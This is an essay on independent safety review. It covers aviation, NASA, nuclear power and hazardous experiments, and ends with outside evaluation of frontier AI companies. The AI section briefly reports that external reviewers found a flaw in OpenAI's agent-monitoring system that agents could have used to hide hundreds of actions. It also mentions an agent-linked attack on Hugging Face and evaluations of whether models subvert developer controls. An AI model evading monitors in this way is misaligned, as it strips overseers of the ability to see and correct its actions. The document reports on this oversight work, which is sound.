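The strongest evidence for delegation is the safety record. In the 20 years before 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95%, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee. In 2017, the safest year on record worldwide, about 50 of 4.1 billion passengers died, or 12.2 per billion. Delegation was in use throughout, so it doesn't make flying generally dangerous, but the record doesn't show that it caused the improvement. Pilot training, better engines, collision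 warnings and independent accident investigations all contributed, and there is no comparable industry without delegation to measure against.

Boeing also has strong financial reasons to build safe aircraft, but these did not prevent the MAX crisis, which cost it tens of billions of dollars. Suppose for illustration that Boeing expected such a disaster to cost $20 billion. The $200–400 million it would save by avoiding simulator training would then equal the expected loss from a 1–2% chance of disaster. A manager who thought the chance was much smaller would have considered the training a waste of money.

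Delegation seems to work well for familiar parts with established tests and a long record of failures to learn from. MCAS was new, and the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it how new and how powerful the system was. Boeing's description influenced how closely the FAA examined MCAS, so even a regulator with many more engineers might have assigned them to other parts of the aircraft. A company can reasonably carry out most of the tests on its own product, but it should have much less control over which parts count as critical. The people who check its results also need a protected way to report doubts to the regulator.

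### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

NASA, the US space agency, had a similar problem, although it had no shareholders and no sales contract that penalised caution. During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

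NASA's requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam had been coming off the tank for years. Each safe return made the next loss of foam look more acceptable, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described the same process in her 1996 book on the 1986 Challenger disaster and called it the "normalization of deviance".

In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked for the causes of the accident in NASA's organisation as well as in the foam strike. The shuttle's programme managers were responsible for its budget and schedule and could also waive its technical requirements. Of the shuttle's 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, 3,233 were flying under waivers. The safety staff who were supposed to check the programme depended on it for much of their funding. NASA was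 also trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for a stage of the International Space Station, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, and managers turned down or cancelled every attempt. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone should have had to prove it was safe. The engineers couldn't prove it was unsafe without the pictures. Reviewers who bear the burden of proof and can't demand evidence will almost always be overruled when their concerns threaten a schedule.

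The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on all waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA first placed this authority under its chief engineer at headquarters. In 2006 NASA adopted a looser arrangement that relies more on engineering directors at its field centres, with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. The authorities' staff work close to the projects but report outside the programme's chain of command. They can refuse a waiver, and disputes can go to the head of NASA.

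The launch of the shuttle Discovery in July 2006 was a serious test. NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both voted against flying because foam might still come off part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery flew and returned safely. The two officials had accepted his decision without a formal appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged.

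The authority therefore could not veto the launch, but it made the disagreement visible, and the person who accepted the risk had to do so openly after hearing the objections. During Columbia's last flight, by contrast, the engineers' worries never reached the top of the agency.

The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without another loss, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68%.

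### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission criticised both the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

INPO has traditionally sent a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes INPO staff and experienced employees of other companies. For about two weeks, they watch operators at work, interview staff and examine records. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It reveals the ratings at a private meeting of chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face their peers, but doesn't publish them. The industry's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires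 membership of INPO and charges less for plants with better ratings.

This arrangement deals with several problems that Boeing and NASA had. The inspectors know the work, because many of them do the same job elsewhere, but they don't answer to the plant's managers. The plant can't choose more lenient inspectors or hide its control room from them. A poor rating costs money. An executive who might ignore a government inspector will also probably find it harder to ignore every other chief executive in the industry.

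American plants became much more reliable after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one, and plants' output rose from less than 60% of the maximum possible to about 90%. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but every company joined, so there are no non-member plants to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. Commercial incentives may have helped too, because a plant earns nothing while it is shut down. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Catherine Hausman, 2014) found that plants did not become less safe after their owners sold them to companies in competitive electricity markets, and by some measures they improved.

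INPO's record also includes a near miss. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The damage had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. INPO keeps its plant ratings private, so outsiders can't check how often highly rated plants later had problems.

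The companies supported INPO because an accident at any plant can turn the public against all of them, which is the point of the title of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, for instance, Germany closed eight reactors. Under American law, every reactor owner may also have to contribute more than $150 million per reactor to compensate the victims of a severe accident at any plant.

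An example shows how far this shared interest goes. Suppose a major accident would cost the company responsible $10 billion, the other companies $20 billion between them and the public another $70 billion. A safety upgrade at one plant would reduce the yearly chance of such an accident by one in 1,000.

| Who decides | Harm they count | Most they would spend on the upgrade each year |
|---|---|---|
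| The plant's owner | $10 billion | $10 million |
| The whole industry | $30 billion | $30 million |
| Society | $100 billion | $100 million |

If the upgrade costs $25 million a year, the owner won't buy it voluntarily, but the rest of the industry has good reason to insist on it. If it costs $60 million, the industry will accept going without it, and only a public regulator has a reason to require it. Because a scandal at one plant harms all the companies, they are good at finding one another's problems but poor at telling the public about them.

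Some dangerous industries lack this incentive. When a Boeing aircraft crashes, Airbus may gain customers. In 1979, by contrast, most American power companies had regional monopolies, so they could share information about their plants without helping a competitor.

A shared reputation is not enough either. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspections or real penalties, so a company could benefit from its reputation without doing what it required.

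Although INPO had its own inspections and a link to insurance, it still needed the government's backing. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the plant's owner to make the necessary changes. In March 1987 the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. Early the next year INPO's president sent the owner's directors a severe letter about the company's management, and its two top executives soon left.

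## Review before hazardous scientific experiments

Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because people studied accidents and changed their methods. Some experiments can't be made safer this way because the first accident could be irreversible, such as the worldwide spread of a virus or the destruction of the planet. Reviewers therefore have to finish their work before such an experiment starts. Scientists have faced this problem in at least four well-documented cases.

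| Case | Who reviewed | When | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb test, 1945 | The project's own physicists | From 1942 | The project's leaders |
| Particle colliders, 1999 and 2008 | Physicists chosen by the laboratories | Shortly before start-up | The laboratories and their funders |
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Researchers in the field, then federal and local committees | During a voluntary pause, then before riskier experiments | Mainly funders |
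| Research on dangerous pathogens, from 2011 | At first mostly the funders, now also a federal review body | At first largely after the experiments, now before funding | The funding agency |

### Igniting the atmosphere

At Berkeley in 1942, physicists working towards an atomic bomb asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might heat the next layer of air and spread until it had burned the whole atmosphere. Horgan writes in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer feared this. Colleagues seem to have reassured him fairly quickly, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

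The physicists compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy as radiation. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues set out the calculation in a 1946 report, a year after the test. Where they lacked data, they made pessimistic assumptions, for example that nitrogen nuclei reacted every time they collided. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, although the margin shrank to a factor of 1.6 at temperatures that no bomb of the time could reach. Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that Konopinski and his colleagues also admitted the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and asked for further work.

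Hans Bethe, who led the Manhattan Project's theory division, says in Horgan's interview *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he was completely certain before the Trinity test that the explosion would not destroy the world. His one worry was that a part he had helped to design would fail. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world hours before it happened.

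The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, another of the project's leaders, said he had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, and the 1946 report contains no such estimate. If Compton did set this limit, he was accepting up to about 7,000 expected deaths (a three-in-a-million chance of killing the 2.3 billion people then alive) on behalf of people who knew nothing about it.

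The project's secrecy ruled out a public review. The reviewers would have died with everyone else in a catastrophe, so they had good reason to get the physics right, but they also worked under a deadline. President Truman was about to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, and if the test had been postponed, he would have entered the talks without knowing whether the bomb worked. Compton had told Buck that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of mankind, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the test.

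The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but nine years later scientists from the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. They expected the Castle Bravo test of March 1954 to release the energy of 4–8 million tons of TNT, and it released 15 million. Despite their expertise and the high stakes, they had not caught that their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

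### The colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. In 1999, before it started operating, people worried that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek published a reply to calm them but mentioned another danger, which he called "not plausible". The danger was that a collision might produce a strangelet, a clump of matter containing an unusual kind of quark, which could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes how his reply set off a new controversy.

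Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek and Wit Busza, to report on possible disasters at its collider, RHIC. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000) concluded that well-established physics "firmly excluded" the disasters and that there was no reason to delay. Wilczek had already stated his conclusion publicly, and Busza led one of the experiments planned for the collider.

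CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, did much the same for its larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and three colleagues (2008) confirmed an earlier finding that the collisions presented no danger. Four of the five worked at CERN. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had also co-written the black hole study they relied on. Johnson objects that this study was not yet public when they used it, and that they claimed more than it did. A committee of outside physicists who advise CERN's council endorsed the report, but CERN's own institutions made the decision. No court assessed the physics. Opponents sued in Hawaii, but a judge dismissed the case because the American share of the project was too small to give the court jurisdiction.

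The safety argument also kept changing. Wilczek had argued in 1999 that colliders could not make black holes, but new theories soon undermined his assumptions. Physicists then relied on the prediction that any black hole would evaporate at once, though nobody has observed such evaporation. By 2008 they had added evidence from dense stars, which would have collapsed long ago if such black holes were dangerous. The changes alone don't show whether physicists reached the conclusion first and found reasons later, or whether the machines really were safe on several independent grounds. But they do show that an argument can look conclusive to leading experts and fail within a few years.

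### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this possibility does to a very small risk estimate. Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Experts who calculate a risk are giving P(X | A), the chance of disaster if their argument is right. Everyone else needs P(X), the chance of disaster:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

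Suppose that experts put the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument has a serious flaw, and if it has one, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷.

The total risk is about one in ten million, roughly 100 times the experts' figure. About 99% of it comes from the chance that the experts are wrong. Ord and colleagues use a one in 1,000 chance of disaster in their example, which makes the total risk a thousand times the claimed risk.

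A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical research in which journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. One estimate put the risk from strangelets at RHIC below two in a billion per year, but the calculation took around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

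That estimate had a flaw. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or visibly destroying stars. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe an intact Earth even if such disasters were common. They corrected the argument with evidence on when planets formed and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year.

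In this episode, experts had missed a basic flaw in an argument about the end of the world, but correcting it lowered the estimated risk, so the flaw had hidden no danger. Most errors probably don't turn a safe experiment into a deadly one, which is a reason to set P(X | not A) low, though how low is very hard to say. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw was one in 10,000, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had given a good argument for a figure that low.

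The formula arguably doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. No known mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. This reasoning doesn't cover colliders, which did have a proposed mechanism for disaster, however unlikely.

### What a reviewer changes

A reviewer can lower P(not A) by looking for flaws and finding none. The table is based on the example above and on the assumption that a good reviewer catches 90% of flaws.

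| What happens | Chance of a flaw afterwards | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| The experts refine their own estimate to one in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| One reviewer finds no flaw | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| Two reviewers with unrelated blind spots find no flaw | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| Any number of reviewers find no flaw, but half of all possible flaws lie in assumptions they share | at least 1 in 2,000 | at least 1 in 20 million |

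Refining the original estimate helps very little, because nearly all of the risk lies elsewhere. In the last row, a hundred reviewers do worse than one reviewer with no systematic blind spot. Ten particle physicists can check one another's algebra, but if their whole field has misunderstood black holes, they will probably all accept the argument.

A separate argument for the same conclusion can help even when the original one can't be improved. The 2008 study of black holes is a good example. It first argued that they would evaporate. It then argued that any stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. For the remaining cases, it used the survival of dense stars to show that any black hole would grow too slowly to matter. All three arguments would have to fail before the Earth was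 in danger. They share some physics, so their chances of failure can't be multiplied, but together they are much stronger than any one of them.

Assigning someone to attack the argument may also uncover shared assumptions. Kent wrote *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* as a contribution from an imaginary opposing team. He explains that physicists normally ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, because research would otherwise be very slow. This habit is sensible in everyday science but dangerous here, where even a one in a million chance of error matters. Neither Brookhaven nor CERN set up an opposing team with equal standing. Doing so would have answered the criticism of their assessors better than adding more physicists who agreed.

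No amount of checking can settle how much risk society should accept. Physicists are well placed to estimate the chance of a strangelet, but they have no special authority to decide what risk of killing everyone is worth taking for the sake of physics.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

Unlike the collider physicists, biologists could test some of the dangers of their experiments on a small scale. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of work until scientists had assessed the dangers.

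About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They also agreed that scientists should not yet do some experiments, such as those with highly dangerous pathogens.

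The participants were judging their own field, and many wanted to get back to work. They also wanted to keep Congress from writing the rules, and they mostly left aside biological weapons and ethics. But they had paused the work before debating its risks, which gave them a reason to agree on precautions. At Brookhaven and CERN, the machines were almost ready, so the assessors would have needed to find a reason to stop.

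The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. The federal Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised NIH on the rules and the riskier experiments, while local committees handled most of the others. The government later added more members from outside the field to the federal committee. The committee's advice had influence because NIH could withdraw funding from institutions that broke the rules, but companies without federal grants followed them only voluntarily.

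NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as evidence accumulated. In one experiment, scientists working under strict containment put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. This is a good way to loosen a safety rule, because the researchers first produced evidence and NIH then changed the rule in public. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, reduces paperwork for low-risk research and strengthens the local committees.

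### Dangerous pathogens

In late 2011 the public learned that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. NIH had helped fund both teams. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. A federal advisory board considered whether journals should publish the full methods. It first advised against publication, then changed its mind. The teams had created the viruses before this review, so they had already taken whatever risk of an accident the work involved.

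Wain-Hobson (2026) complains in *The Fauci factor* that the government commissioned a proper study of the risks and benefits only after the controversy had begun. He is a virologist and a long-standing critic of the research, but he is right about the order of events. The government issued oversight policies in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and replaced them all in July 2026.

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. This covers work with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment, if it could do serious harm to society. Research that might lead to such an outcome can go ahead after review:

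1. The lead researcher decides whether a proposal falls under the policy and confirms the decision in writing.
2. The institution certifies the proposal. If the work is potentially dangerous, a committee of at least five people without conflicts of interest joins the researcher in weighing the risks and planning precautions.
3. The funding agency checks the researcher's answer and sends potentially dangerous proposals to a national review body.
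4. The body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the work.

The policy puts the review at the right time and gives the agency real power, since most academic projects can't start without money. Its weak point is the first step, self-certification. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes placing responsibility on the researcher, who knows the work best. But the researcher also has the most to lose from a "yes". Institutions and agencies are supposed to catch wrong answers, and the national body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year, a little more than the share of readings that engineers rechecked in Gujarat. However, it doesn't have to audit any. Even if it audited the full 25% and always caught false answers, the penalty would need to be more than four times the gain from a false answer to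 deter one. Losing federal funding for up to five years would probably be enough for most laboratories.

The policy calls the review body an "independent third party", but the agencies that fund the research will set it up, and officials will sit on it. Its advice doesn't bind the agencies. The boundary between banned and reviewable work is also unclear, because it depends on whether a risk is "substantial". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will complicate matters.

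### Delay and displacement

Scientists who oppose such reviews usually argue that delay also causes deaths. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, wrote in 2012 that lengthy debate could "delay or even immobilize" important experiments. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports a similar objection to the 2026 policy from the American Society for Microbiology, which says that shutting down such broad categories of research will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

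The length of the delay varied widely between these cases. CERN's physicists reviewed the LHC while engineers were still building it, so the review caused little or no delay, whereas a faulty magnet connection later stopped the machine for about 14 months. The voluntary pause on recombinant DNA lasted about seven months, although some work waited for the 1976 guidelines. US regulators approved insulin made by modified bacteria in 1982, so the pause didn't ruin the field. Pathogen researchers waited longer. They planned to pause bird flu experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, and the US government froze funding for some gain-of-function work from 2014 to 2017. A review delays work least when it starts early and has a deadline, and most when it starts in the middle of a scandal.

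The formula gives a rough idea of how much delay is worth accepting. With 6.5 billion people alive, as when Ord and colleagues wrote, a one in ten million chance of killing everyone equals about 650 expected deaths. A reviewer who catches 90% of flaws would prevent about 585 of those deaths, but only if the experiment stops whenever the reviewer finds a flaw. If the laboratory can ignore the reviewer, the review may prevent none. A few months' delay to a collider seems worth accepting. The comparison is harder for vaccine research, where delay might lead to thousands of deaths, and anyone who wants to skip the review should have to show that the particular experiment is likely to save those lives.

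Strict rules may also push work to places with laxer ones. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients in Israel and Italy an experimental gene treatment without his university's approval. NIH later took away some of his funding. Even if no one moves, delaying a project can help its rivals. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN. Recombinant DNA research had less of this problem because foreign scientists had taken part in the Asilomar conference, and Britain and other countries adopted similar precautions.

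The 2026 policy closes one such route by refusing federal money for research in countries or institutions that the government considers a concern. Universities that take federal money must also report potentially dangerous work paid for by others. But private laboratories without federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, which leaves a larger route open within the United States. According to the policy, stopping potentially dangerous work everywhere in the country would take a new law.

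## Outside review of frontier AI companies

Outsiders examine frontier AI companies nearly always by invitation. No American or British regulator has to approve a model before its release. The companies also raise their own money, so no public funder can stop their work the way a US agency can stop a dangerous virus experiment by refusing to fund it.

### Who does the examining

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test advanced models, sometimes before release. They don't need the companies' money, and they can consult officials with classified knowledge about weapons. But companies hand over their models voluntarily, and neither body can forbid a release.

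Several nonprofits do similar work, and METR, in Berkeley, California, is the most prominent. It accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese systems whose weights anyone can download. A company that does not release its weights can largely decide whether METR gets access to a model before the public does.

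Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will fund it directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties.

Reviewers may test a model or audit a company, and the two are easy to confuse. A test shows what a model can do, or how it behaves, under certain conditions. An audit checks whether the company follows its safety policy, keeps its systems secure and has evidence for what it tells the public. A model can pass every test while its developer runs other, unreleased models with poor supervision. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished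 model could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo isn't neutral, since it wants to do the embedded work it recommends, but it is right about the timing.

### A test before release

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, is fairly typical. METR chose the main test, its own collection of software tasks, which it uses to estimate how long a job a model can complete. OpenAI supplied the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that ordinary users don't see, and answered a questionnaire about key safety claims.

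METR accessed the model remotely and could set tasks and read the answers, but could not inspect the weights. OpenAI decided when access began, which determined how long METR had before the launch. METR also signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

METR was independent in its funding and methods, but it depended on OpenAI for access, timing and permission to publish. METR also warned that its result depended heavily on how it chose to score the runs. OpenAI describes tests like this as a supplement to its own tests under its Preparedness Framework. They inform the decision to release a model, but OpenAI makes that decision.

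### Checking a company's claims

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to audits. In these reports, Anthropic argues that the danger from its current models is low. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

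METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report and is more favourable. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR probably could not have reached that finding by testing the models alone, because it also needed the private version of the report and other internal data. But its disagreement did not oblige Anthropic to do anything. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to METR's work by promising a company report on how fast Anthropic is progressing and where it stands under the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

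### The proposal for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, is the most detailed plan for turning such reviews into a profession. It defines an audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information, so a review based only on a company's published documents would not count as an audit.

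The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. Auditors would look at the whole company, including its hardware, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much to trust each audit's conclusions.

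| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge particular systems | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum |
| AAL-2 | They see more private information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | They take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
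| AAL-4 | They can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues say that the two highest levels are beyond current technology and organisation, and call for research and early trials to change that. Until then, an audit will be much better at correcting an optimistic company than at catching a dishonest one. An auditor can correct an optimistic company's wrong conclusions because the company shares its real records, but a company that is abusing its power can withhold the records that matter, and an auditor at the lower levels may never know they exist.

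Auditors' access would depend on the scope of the audit and the level of assurance. It could include a model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system might summarise data too sensitive to share. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would expire when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a fresh review.

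The rules on independence deal with several problems that auditors had in other industries:

- Auditors disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.
- People who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, wait out a cooling-off period.
- A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, the body that inspects American company auditors, can hold AI auditors to account, for instance by withdrawing their accreditation.

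The proposal is less definite about who should pay. It says that alternatives to payment by the audited company "should also be urgently explored". The central fund that paid Gujarat's pollution auditors is one model to start from.

The many people who wrote the proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have more work if companies adopted it. Someone else should probably write the accreditation rules, though this interest doesn't make the plan wrong.

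### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and their findings came out in August 2026. During the investigation, METR published a general proposal on how outsiders should investigate such incidents. Investigators would examine transcripts of what the agents did, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

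All of that evidence belongs to the company under investigation. American air accident investigators can demand records by law after a crash, whereas METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI had a reason to cooperate, because an outside report is more useful in its defence than one it writes itself, as in its reply to California's lawsuit. A company that expects a damning report has less reason to invite one, so the worst incidents may be the least likely to be investigated voluntarily.

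METR and Redwood also reviewed the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, in a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the terms:

- Each organisation sent one researcher, whom OpenAI's staff accompanied on site.
- The researchers could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, using OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.
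- OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary.
- OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently reveal that it had done so.

Even on these terms, two researchers found several new weaknesses in three weeks, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using. The researchers had not checked the fixes, so the public again has to rely on OpenAI's word that the monitors work.

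The ban on disclosing redactions was the worst of the terms, because it left readers unable to tell a complete account from a heavily edited one. A company can let a reviewer say where evidence was removed without revealing the evidence. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future, and METR's later agreement with Anthropic included the right to disclose redactions.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

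On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR has begun. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its own practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge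 these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic plans to give other evaluators less access than METR, which is in the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without the company's approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier see less, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the part of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face about joining the evaluators.

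The redactions can be extensive, as another METR project at Anthropic showed. METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. McCandlish says this work began well before the September pledge and is separate from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

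The review was still useful. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence and estimated that the company's overall progress had sped up much less, plausibly to between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier rate. It also published a conclusion that was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace. But outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

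OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Their terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's agreement with METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
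|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks |
| What they examine | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
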